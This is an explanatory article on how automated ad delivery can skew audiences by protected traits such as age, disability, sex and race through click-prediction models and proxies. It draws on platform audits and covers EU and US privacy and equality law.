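# Excluding protected traits from automated ad targeting when the system cannot see them

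## How an ad system chooses its audience, and which traits are protected

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Google take milliseconds to choose which ad to show each person, largely using machine-learning models trained on past clicks and purchases. Many countries forbid unequal treatment by age, disability, race or sex in fields such as housing and employment, and those laws can apply to advertising. A model that only predicts who will respond to an ad can conflict with these laws by showing the ad mostly to young people or mostly to men, even if nobody asked for that. A company that wants to prevent this often does not know which of its users have the protected trait, or what the model's groupings of people represent.

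A complaint from December 2022 shows the pattern for age. Real Women in Trucking, a US association of women truck drivers, filed a charge against Facebook's owner, Meta, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), a summary by the association's lawyers, Gupta Wessler, reports that 11% of the audience for one truck-driving job ad was 55 or older, compared with 28% of Facebook users interested in job hunting. For a home-care aide ad, the share was 1%. Some employers asked for all ages and genders but got audiences that were over 99% male or over 99% under 55.

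These are one side's allegations, and the comparison is rough. The 28% figure covers job hunters on Facebook in general, not the people eligible for a particular ad in a particular place. The charge also lists three ads that excluded everyone above a set age, so a young audience alone does not prove that the algorithm sorted people by age. A year later the AARP Foundation (2023), whose lawyers had joined the case, reported that the EEOC was still investigating.

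There is no comparable number for disability. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of disability discrimination, among other kinds, in its *Charge of Discrimination* of March 2019, but the charge doesn't count the disabled people in any ad's audience. Facebook requires everyone who joins to give a birth date and a gender, according to the complaint summarised in the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2022). It has no such record of who is disabled.

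### From upload to screen

An advertiser on Facebook first chooses who is eligible to see its ad, a step called targeting. In the system the California Court of Appeal described, every advertiser had to set an age range, a gender and a location, and could add or exclude thousands of interests and behaviours. The default audience was everyone aged 18 and over. Advertisers could also upload a list of customers and have Facebook find similar people, using a tool called Lookalike Audiences. In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from excluding people by age in job, housing and credit ads. The agreement did not cover insurance, and one life insurer in the case had limited its ad to people aged 25 to 45.

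This insurer leaves the defaults alone. Suppose, using figures from the same complaint, that 500,000 people are eligible to see its ad and its budget buys 50,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of the ad to one person). Targeting settles little about who sees the ad, because someone still has to pick which eligible people get the impressions. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) calls this step delivery and defines it as the machine-learning process that determines who within the target audience sees an ad.

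Delivery happens separately for each person and each slot. When an eligible user scrolls towards a space for an ad, the system gathers the ads that could go there, cuts the list down in several ranking stages and enters the survivors in an auction, as Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe from inside Meta. For each ad, a relevance model estimates how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads, citing the outside reviewer of a legal settlement between Meta and the US government:

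Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Multiplying the first two terms gives the value of one impression to the advertiser. If a click is worth $2 and the chance of a click is 3%, showing the ad is worth six cents. The quality score represents how good the ad itself is, including its image and text. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget instead of setting a bid for each person. Meta then bids for them and does not report the individual bids to them.

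This example applies the formula to two users, with invented numbers. Dana is 34 and Walter is 61. Both are eligible for the insurance ad, and in each of their auctions its strongest competitor is a mobile game ad with a total value of 0.05.

| | Dana, 34 | Walter, 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser bid per click | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 3% | 1% |
| Ad quality score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
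| Total value of the insurance ad | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total value of the game ad | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ad shown | insurance | game |

The calculation does not use age. Dana sees the insurance ad because the model predicts a higher click rate for her, and the insurer would have to bid more than $4 a click to reach Walter. A small difference in estimated click rate can also decide whether someone sees the ad at all, because at a $2 bid the ad wins whenever the rate is above 2% and loses whenever it is below. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible, 280 of them are 55 or older, and the estimated rate is above 2% for 40% of the younger group and 12.5% of the older group. The ad then reaches 288 younger people and 35 older ones, so older people make up 28% of the eligible pool but only 11% of the audience.

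This can happen even if the model's prediction about Walter is accurate. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists real differences in how often groups engage with ads among the main causes of skewed delivery, along with predicted relevance and competition. Competition affects the last number in each auction, the rival's value. If other advertisers wanted Walter enough to push that value to 0.08, he would miss the insurance ad even with Dana's 3%. A Facebook help page that HUD quotes once told advertisers that the system would spend more of the budget on men if opportunities were more plentiful and cheaper among men.

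Outside tests also show that targeting alone does not determine who sees an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that delivery alone skewed audiences, and *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) found that ads for jobs in artificial intelligence went almost entirely to people under 35. Other companies use the same basic design as Meta. Google ranks ads on other companies' websites by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, its chatbot picks ads through an auction weighted by relevance, using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, some signals from earlier use.

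### Embeddings and clusters

In a modern system, the estimated action rate comes mostly from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which the model represents a person, an ad or a text. Real lists are long, but in a simplified example with two numbers each, Dana is (0.9, 0.2), Walter is (0.3, 0.8) and the insurance ad is (1.0, 0.1). The simplest kind of model multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. Dana scores 0.92 against the ad and Walter 0.38, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities, such as 3% and 1%.

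The system learns these numbers through training; no engineer chooses them. Training starts from arbitrary values and goes through a record of past impressions in batches. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the values slightly so that the predictions come closer to what people did. Users who respond to the same ads tend to end up with similar lists. Because training adjusts the numbers only to improve predictions, the first number might track something like "has a mortgage", or a combination of forty habits with no name.

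Meta's current version works in two stages. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a large model first processes thousands of a user's past actions in order (views, clicks, purchases) and stores the resulting embedding. When an ad slot comes up, a faster model combines the stored embedding with fresh signals and the candidate ads. Meta credits this design, together with other modelling changes, with 6% more conversions (purchases or other results the advertiser wants) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. These gains are a commercial reason to use ever longer histories, which can contain more traces of a person's age or health.

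A cluster is a set of people whom an algorithm groups together because their data are similar. Each person's embedding is like a point on a map. A common method places a fixed number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Meta describes a more elaborate method in a post on a research project called Hierarchical Interest Representation. In that method, a model learns to put a broad and a narrow view of the same user's connections into the same "interest cluster", and a balancing rule stops everyone from landing in one group. Meta also acknowledges in the post that embeddings are not naturally suited to human interpretation.

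Staff can look at what a cluster's members click on and call it "new parents", but that label is a guess made afterwards, and the system runs just as well without it. HUD alleged that grouping users in this way "inevitably recreates groupings defined by their protected class". That is a strong claim, since the result depends on the data. Meta accepts a milder version in describing its own correction system, saying that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different demographic groups even where advertisers cannot target by age or gender.

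### Protected attributes and sensitive categories

Ad targeting can raise issues under both equality law and privacy law. Equality law concerns how people are treated. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of her race breaks it, even though her race was never a secret. Privacy law concerns how information is handled, so a pharmacy that passes on a list of its customers with HIV can break it even if every customer got the same service. A protected attribute is a trait on which equality law forbids certain unequal treatment. A sensitive category is a kind of information that a privacy law, or a company's own policy, bars from use in choosing ads.

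The protected traits vary by field, with some overlap. The Fair Housing Act, the US law behind HUD's case, covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to the Justice Department's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms*, but it does not cover age. In employment, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which governs businesses generally, does not name age either, but the California Court of Appeal treats the statute's list as illustrative and age as covered.

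Under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may use "special categories" of data only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. These categories include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Information about a disability normally counts as health data. Age and sex are not special categories, although EU law forbids employers to discriminate on either ground.

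| Trait | US housing (Fair Housing Act) | US employment (federal law) | GDPR special category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | no | yes, from 40 | no |
| Disability | yes | yes | yes, normally as health data |
| Sex | yes | yes | no |
| Religion | yes | yes | yes |
| Political opinions | no | no (private employers) | yes |

To check whether older people get fewer job ads, a platform needs to know its users' ages, and the GDPR treats a birth date as ordinary personal data. To check the same for disabled people, it needs records of who is disabled, which privacy law discourages it from keeping. Disability is protected by both discrimination law and privacy law, but the privacy protection makes it harder to check whether a platform complies with discrimination law.

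### What it means that a system "cannot see" a trait

The phrase covers three situations, and a provider can be in more than one of them at once.

Sometimes nobody has collected the trait, as with disability on Facebook and gender for many Google users. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and advertisers can target users labelled male or female but cannot directly target those labelled unknown, as Corpus and Koenecke found when they worked with a US state agency on ads for small-business support. Users without a gender label are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which is associated with low income. A provider can try to estimate a missing trait. OpenAI, for example, relies partly on age prediction to identify accounts belonging to under-18s, and shows no ads to the accounts it identifies.

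In other cases, a record of the trait exists, but the model or the company does not receive it. Meta holds Facebook users' birth dates and genders, but when Timmaraju and colleagues built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the eligible one, they excluded from its embedding every input that contained a protected trait or derived from one. The component that adjusts the bids receives the embedding and a signal of which groups the ad is under-serving, computed from batched counts with random noise added. It never receives an individual's gender or race. Under FLoC, a proposal that Google has since dropped, the browser would have worked out a user's cluster from the sites visited and passed on only the cluster's number. Meta could check its work against the birth dates it holds, but a website that received a FLoC number had no such records.

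Finally, the model's groups may have no names even when the platform has the trait on file. If cluster 4,117 rarely gets the insurance ad and the platform holds birth dates, an analyst can count in minutes how many of its members are over 55, without working out what else they have in common. The platform has no comparable record of disability, so the analyst can only look at what the members read, and a group that reads about hearing aids might consist of deaf people, their adult children, or audiologists.

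## How a relevance model sorts people by a trait it was never given

Reading about hearing aids is a proxy for deafness: it correlates with the trait and can stand in for it, even though plenty of hearing people do it too. Several pieces of data can also form a proxy together when none of them would be much use alone. Ad platforms hold a great many proxies, and it is easy to slide from there to the claim that a platform knows who is deaf, or that deaf people see different ads. Four conditions tend to get mixed up here:

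- The data correlate with the trait.
- The model's representation of a person, such as an embedding, contains enough information for someone to predict the trait from it.
- A model explicitly predicts the trait and produces an estimated label, such as "probably over 55".
- The output varies with the trait, for example because older people see an ad less often.

A platform can log data that correlates with a trait without encoding the trait in its embeddings, predicting it, or using it to deliver ads. Suppose the platform logs the font size on every phone, which tends to be larger for older people. If font size doesn't help predict clicks, nothing in training favors preserving it, and the embeddings may carry no trace of it. If they do carry a trace, an analyst who had some users' birth dates could train a small model to guess age from the embeddings more accurately than chance. But the company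 may never build that model, even though it could predict age. Or it may build the model only to check its ads and never use the guesses in delivery, so that an ad still reaches old and young people at the same rate.

An ad's audience can also be skewed on a trait that the system has predicted nothing about. *Discrimination through optimization*, by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, ran one ad on Facebook with the same targeting and daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. Price is the likely reason, since an ad with a small budget would lose most of the auctions for women if other advertisers bid more for them.

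The closest evidence for disability is an older experiment on Google. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) sent 500 automated browsers to the 100 top-ranked websites about disability while 500 others sat idle, then had all of them collect ads from a news site. The browsers that had visited the disability sites got 1,076 ads for mobility lifters and standing wheelchairs, while the idle ones got none. Google's settings page, which showed users the interests Google had inferred about them, listed nothing directly related to disability.

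The ads followed a close correlate of disability with no visible disability label, although the experiment can't rule out a label that Google didn't show on the page. Datta and colleagues suspect a simpler mechanism called remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its site. Both ads led to a site among the 100. Remarketing requires only a list of visitors, which would also include a woman shopping for her father's wheelchair. Similar tests with sites about mental disorders and infertility found no significant difference in the ads.

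### How weak signals add up

Most proxies are much weaker than a visit to a wheelchair seller, but they can still be informative in combination. In an example with invented numbers, 5% of 100,000 users have a disability, and there are three signals: watching videos with captions, searching for step-free routes, and having groceries delivered. Each signal is three times as common among disabled users (30%) as among everyone else (10%). The signals are also independent within each group, meaning that a disabled user who watches with captions is no more likely than another disabled user to search for step-free routes.

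| Users who show | Disabled | Not disabled | Share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| any or no signals | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| captions | 1,500 | 9,500 | 14% |
| captions and step-free routes | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| all three signals | 135 | 95 | 59% |

The same calculation is quicker using odds. The odds that a random user is disabled are 1 to 19, and each signal triples them, so after three signals they are 27 to 19, a probability of 59%. A fourth signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 81%.

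This result depends heavily on the three signals being independent. If they always appeared together, the second and third would add nothing and the figure would stay at 14%. Real signals fall somewhere between these two cases. The full set of signals is a fairly good sign of disability, but even in this generous example it picks out only 135 of the 5,000 disabled users.

A relevance model learns how often people with these signals respond to an ad. It has no column for disability and never calculates the 59%. Suppose disabled users click on an insurance ad 1% of the time and everyone else 3% of the time. The average click rate among the 230 users with all three signals is then about 1.8%, and training pushes the model's estimate towards that number. In the earlier auction against a mobile game, the insurance ad needed an estimated click rate above 2% to win at a bid of $2, so at 1.8% it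 loses for all 230 users.

The system therefore withholds the ad from 2.7% of disabled users and 0.1% of everyone else. Disabled users are 27 times as likely not to see it, even though no part of the system estimated whether anyone is disabled. The sorting is less precise than it would be with a disability label, because 95 people who only resemble disabled users don't see the ad, while 4,865 disabled users still do. A model with the true label would have given every disabled user a rate of 1% and shown the ad to none of them. Real systems use thousands of signals instead of three, which can bring the result closer to what a label would produce.

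### Measuring the skew with paired ads

Nobody outside a platform can read its relevance scores, so auditors study the audience an ad reaches. A single ad proves little. If 60% of its audience is male, perhaps more men were online that day, or rival advertisers outbid the ad's buyer for women.

*Discrimination through optimization* controlled for who was online and what rival advertisers bid by running different ads at the same time, with the same targeting and budget. Any remaining difference between the ads' audiences then comes from how the platform's system evaluates the ads. This design rules out the advertiser's targeting as a cause, but not its choice of words and pictures.

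Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, which list race, they uploaded white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. When Facebook reported a view in one of those areas, they could tell which group the viewer came from. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case people in one city preferred a certain kind of house.

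Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Among housing ads, some reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black.

A lumber job and a cashier job call for different skills, however, so a platform could say it was matching people to work they could do. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this explanation by pairing jobs with similar requirements at employers with different proportions of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.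 The ads used neutral wording and pictures of a logo or an office. If qualifications explained the skew, both ads in a pair should reach the same share of women.

The auditors tested each pair of ads on three separate audiences. On Facebook, all nine trials showed a statistically significant gender gap. On LinkedIn, only one of nine did, and it barely passed the threshold. The LinkedIn result is less certain because LinkedIn does not report gender. The auditors had to infer it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for up to 44% of the impressions they tallied, so they could have missed a small skew.

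The auditors first had the platform show these ads to people likely to apply. They then reran the ads on Facebook with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook only tries to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of nine trials still showed a significant gap. Part of the skew therefore depends on the objective the advertiser chooses, and part appears even when the advertiser has not asked for clicks or applications.

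The same researchers later applied the method to race and higher education in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), which paired for-profit colleges with public ones. In the US, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges, and for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at minorities. The test used colleges that were not very selective and offered online degrees, so that grades and distance would matter little. Each pair of ads was shown to two audiences, and the second swapped the areas used for Black and white voters. The table gives the share of Black people in the for-profit college's audience minus their share in the public college's audience, in percentage points.

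| Pair | Neutral ads | Ads like the colleges' own |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Every gap except the 2-point one is statistically significant. The neutral ads showed a campus or a logo, while the realistic ones showed the faces of students of the race most common in each college's real ads. The advertiser chose the faces, and Meta's system responded to them by showing the ads to a different audience. In another test, an ad for DeVry University, which had faced legal action over deceptive marketing, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. With roughly 1,700 people seeing each ad, chance alone would typically move that gap by less than 2 points.

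Imana and colleagues also point to the learned response rate as the explanation in the 2024 audit. Meta's scores draw on both the person's own history and the behavior of "similar" users. A Black user may get a higher score for a for-profit college because other Black users interacted with such colleges, or because those colleges targeted Black users years ago. The effects of past targeting can therefore persist in the platform's predictions after the advertisers have stopped.

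### Age, disability and the newer audits

Researchers have mostly used the paired method to study gender and race. Age should be easier to study on Facebook, which reports the ages of an ad's audience, and Imana and colleagues expected their 2021 design to work for age too. An auditor would need pairs of similar jobs at employers with younger and older staff. The age skew mentioned earlier, in ads for artificial-intelligence jobs, came from an audit of lookalike audiences rather than the paired method. Disability is harder to study because Facebook's reports do not break audiences down by it. An auditor would first have to assemble a large list of people whose disability status was on record, and then upload it to an advertising company.

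More recent work has moved towards fixes, and in 2025 Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction system from outside the company. Corpus and Koenecke found that between April and November 2024 the state agency's small-business campaign, which ran on Google Search, consistently favoured users whom Google labels male. This is evidence that skew occurs in ordinary campaigns as well as in ads that researchers design to provoke it. But the agency ran no paired ad, and the study compared the campaign's audience with a state population that is half male and half female. More men may have been searching for the keywords the agency had bid on.

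### Recovering traits from the ads a person was shown

If ads follow people's traits, a record of the ads someone sees is a proxy for those traits. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how good a proxy it is. Their data came from 891 Australian Facebook users who filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin, which recorded over 435,000 ad impressions between 2021 and 2023, about 490 per person. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each ad, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session, and combined its output from all the sessions into one profile.

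Chen and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the Australian population. This baseline is weak because the volunteers were not much like the population. Only 3% of them preferred the conservative Coalition, so always answering "Coalition" is right 3% of the time. The last column uses a fairer baseline, the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from the paper's breakdown of who took part.

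| Trait | Language model | Most common answer in the population | Most common answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The ads reveal a good deal about age and something about gender when the model is compared with the fairer baseline of giving everyone the same answer. Its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average, whereas guessing "45 to 54" for everyone would be off by about 1.6 brackets. The gain was only about 3 points for education and party, and for income the model did worse than the baseline. The paper's general claim that a language model can accurately reconstruct private traits from ad streams is therefore too strong for most of the traits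 it tested, which did not include disability.

A single browsing session revealed much less, with 59% accuracy on gender and 20% on age. Stronger models can infer more from a session. On a sample of 100, GPT-5 reached 76% on gender, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human judges, but it was no better than the humans on political party. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

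The study can't show why the ads differed. Some advertisers will have chosen an age range or a gender, others will have left the choice to Facebook, and some ads will have been shown to people because of sites they had already visited. The reason doesn't matter to someone who wants to profile a user, but without it we can't tell whether the relevance model did the sorting.

*Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) simulates an attacker with far less information. An advertiser runs 160 campaigns aimed at 8,000 synthetic users, sees the names of those who visibly react, for instance by commenting, and tries to work out who has a hidden "health interest" label. One version of the attack uses the rule from the disability example, treating the observations as independent so that each one multiplies the odds.

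Given one user with the label and one without, the attacker ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising the interaction rate increased this to only 65%. One reason is that each user left about one visible reaction across all the campaigns, so the attacker had little evidence to combine. When the platform gave the advertiser only totals, the score necessarily fell to 50%, because the attack needs records of individuals. Li also had to choose how strongly the hidden label would affect people's reactions in the simulation, so the 64% can't serve as an estimate for any real platform.

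### Whether real differences in interest explain the skew

A platform could accept all of these measurements and answer that people want different things. On this view, if fewer women want to deliver pizzas, a good relevance model should show them fewer ads for that job. Corpus and Koenecke cite work showing that when groups engage with ads at different rates, forcing equal shares lowers performance even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

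Interest doesn't explain all of the skew. In the budget experiment, the share of men in the audience changed by more than 10 points even though the ad stayed the same. An earlier field test by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, which prompted that experiment, advertised careers in science and technology. Women clicked on the ads at a higher rate than men but saw fewer of them, probably because women cost more to reach.

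Skew that comes from an ad's content is harder to judge. *Discrimination through optimization* describes a test of its source. The researchers took pictures with a stereotypically male or female appeal and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but the image data stayed in the file. Among all US users, the audience was 58% male for ads with invisible "male" pictures and 44% male for ads with invisible "female" ones. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's system must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would like them.

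That rules out one version of the objection, in which the platform merely follows the reactions of an ad's first viewers. The predictions could still be right, since they may be based on years of men clicking on similar pictures. In a second test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad six and a half hours into a run. Within an hour the gender balance of the two audiences had reversed, but neither men's nor women's click rates changed significantly. If the pictures mattered so much to viewers, the click rates should have changed. The result is only suggestive, though, because the platform had already chosen the men and women it predicted were most likely to click.

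The job pairs rule out differences in qualifications, but women may still prefer Instacart to Domino's. The nearly balanced audiences on LinkedIn suggest that advertising these jobs doesn't have to produce a skew like Facebook's, although the two sites have different users. In the education audit, Imana and colleagues acknowledge that family ties to a college or familiarity with its name could make it more relevant to one group. Neither the Google campaign nor the Australian ad records can separate interest from the other causes at all.

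Even a real difference in interest may not justify the size of the skew, because an all-or-nothing auction can turn a small gap in click rates into a large gap in who sees the ad.

A direct test would show an ad to a random sample of the eligible audience, measure each group's click rate, and compare those rates with the makeup of the audience the ad normally reaches. Advertisers can't run this test on Facebook because the platform chooses who sees an ad, even under the reach objective. Meta could run it for age and gender, but not for disability, because it would have no record of which viewers are disabled.

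## When sorting by a correlate counts as inference or as discrimination

In the earlier example, the insurance ad never reached the 230 users who showed all three signals (captions, step-free routes and grocery deliveries), and 135 of them were disabled. Someone who thinks this is unlawful might argue as follows:

1. The system groups people by their behaviour.
2. Most of the people in this group are disabled.
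3. The system treats the group worse than other users.
4. Therefore the system used disability to decide who sees the ad.

A relevance model sorts people with the same inputs as a group, even if nobody defined the group, because they get the same score and lose the same auctions. A platform can object that the model makes no groups and only scores one person at a time, which describes the software correctly but doesn't change how these people are sorted.

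It is hard to prove that most of the group is disabled, because the platform has no record of who is. For discrimination law, the share of the group that is disabled is also usually less useful than the rates at which disabled users and everyone else miss the ad, which were 2.7% and 0.1% in the example. Even if only 20% of a group were disabled, in a population where 5% are, withholding an ad from that group would make disabled people nearly five times as likely as others to miss it. But withholding an ad from a group of ten people who are all disabled would hardly affect disabled users as a whole.

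The platform can argue that missing an ad isn't worse treatment, since anyone may visit the insurer's website and the users may have seen a better offer instead. Whether this argument works depends on what the ad offers. Few people would sue over missing an ad for a mobile game, but a job or an insurance policy can be worth a lot to someone who would have applied for it.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. The model treats a non-disabled person with the same three habits the same way, so it seems natural to say that it used the habits and not the disability. One reply is that the habits help the model predict clicks only because they carry information about disability. In the example, click rates depend only on whether a user is disabled, so the habits would add nothing for an analyst who already knew whether the user was disabled. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, in *Proxy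 Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), use the term proxy discrimination for cases like this, in which neutral-looking data are predictive at least partly because of their link to a protected trait.

People who have groceries delivered might ignore insurance ads because they are busy, whether or not they are disabled. To tell whether busyness or disability explains the pattern, an analyst would have to compare disabled and non-disabled people with the same habits, which again requires knowing who is disabled.

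The law often doesn't require proof that anyone acted on the protected trait itself. Some rules apply when data could reveal a trait, and others apply when a practice hurts one group more than another.

### Privacy law and indirect revelation

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special categories of data, which include data that reveal traits such as religion, or that concern someone's health or sexual orientation. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted this prohibition broadly in three cases where the sensitive fact was not written down anywhere.

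The first, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), was about a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including partners' names. The court held that Article 9 applied because readers can often work out someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not itself sensitive data.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) is closer to advertising. Facebook collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. According to the court, this falls under Article 9 if the visits can reveal sensitive information, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

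In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the EU Court of Justice treated orders for non-prescription medicines, which a German pharmacy sold through Amazon, as health data. Customers might have been buying for someone else, but the judges found it enough that the medicines were intended for the customer with a certain degree of probability, even without certainty. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had considered the link to the customer's own health too loose.

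After these judgments, a platform can't defend itself merely by saying that it never tried to infer anything. But in each case, an ordinary person could see what the data meant. They couldn't do that with a cluster identified only by a number, and the case law can be read in two ways on such clusters.

On a broad reading, data reveal a trait if someone with the right tools could extract it. An analyst with a few thousand disability labels could train a model to guess disability from the embeddings, so the embeddings would be health data, but so would almost any long browsing history. On a narrow reading, someone who holds the data must be able to extract the trait, and a platform with no disability labels may not be able to. The judgments also give no figure for a "certain degree of probability". In the group with all three signals, 59% of users were disabled, compared with 14% of those who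 watched with captions.

A regulator may not need to decide whether sorting people into an unnamed cluster counts as inference, because it can examine the data used to form the cluster. If the past actions behind an embedding include visits to a clinic's website, the platform has probably already processed health data, whatever the cluster means. The regulator would have to decide the question only for a system trained solely on signals that aren't sensitive in themselves, such as font size.

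Explicit consent can lift the GDPR's prohibition, but not the one in Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. That article forbids platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, such as their health, interests or behaviour, so a model that predicts clicks from a person's history very likely qualifies.

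The word "using" is harder to interpret. The DSA's preamble extends the prohibition to profiling categories "based on" sensitive data. That wording fits a cluster built from visits to clinic websites, but it less clearly fits one that happens to contain many disabled people. Neither law would help Walter, the 61-year-old who missed the insurance ad, because age is not a special category.

Enforcement has mostly concerned data with an obvious meaning rather than clusters that nobody can interpret. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing data with advertisers, reasoning that using the app indicates a person's sexual orientation. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by LinkedIn group membership, after campaigners complained under the DSA and the European Commission asked questions. In July 2025 campaigners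 filed a similar complaint about sensitive targeting on X.

A draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing much of the case law above. The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published later that month, but it proposed a new exception for sensitive data left over in the development and operation of AI systems, provided that companies take steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find.

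Some American privacy rules focus more than the EU judgments do on whether a company has made an inference. *Application for Permission to File Brief of Interactive Advertising Bureau, Inc* (2026), a court filing by two trade groups, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Network Advertising Initiative, cites a Colorado rule under which inferences that indicate a health condition count as sensitive data. A company whose model never makes such an inference has a better defence under that wording than under those judgments. The trade groups also point out that age can substitute for more intrusive data. A clinic that can aim an ad at people over 60 has less need to know what they have been reading about their health.

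### Equality law: treatment and effect

In equality law, American and European lawyers distinguish between treating someone worse because of a trait and applying a neutral practice that hurts one group more.

| Type of claim | What the claimant must show | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Worse treatment because of the trait | Narrow exceptions in each law |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice hurts a protected group more | A genuine business need, unless a less harmful alternative would meet it |
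| Direct discrimination (EU) | Worse treatment on grounds of the trait | Few, though more for age |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

A practice that looks neutral can be direct discrimination if it relies on a proxy that tracks a protected trait closely enough. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, who was 61, paid 75p while his wife, also 61, swam free. The House of Lords held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only meant to help pensioners.

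The US Supreme Court considered a looser proxy in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). A company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension was due to vest, and vesting depended on years of service. Older workers tend to have longer service, but the court held that an employer can take account of service while ignoring age, so firing him to stop his pension from vesting was not in itself age discrimination. The court left open whether an employer discriminates by age if it uses pension status as a stand-in for age.

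The group of 230 users is closer to *Hazen Paper* than to the swimming pool case because it includes 95 people who aren't disabled and leaves out 4,865 who are. A claim of direct discrimination would therefore be difficult. A claim based on the effect looks stronger, but the platform would answer that predicting clicks serves a legitimate commercial purpose. The dispute would then be over whether it could have served that purpose in a less harmful way.

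Effect-based claims also don't cover every ad. EU law forbids age and disability discrimination in employment, but not generally in the sale of insurance, although some national laws go further. A person over 55 in the EU who isn't shown a truck-driving job ad therefore has a firmer basis for a complaint than one who isn't shown a life insurance ad. The EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services also excludes the content of media and advertising.

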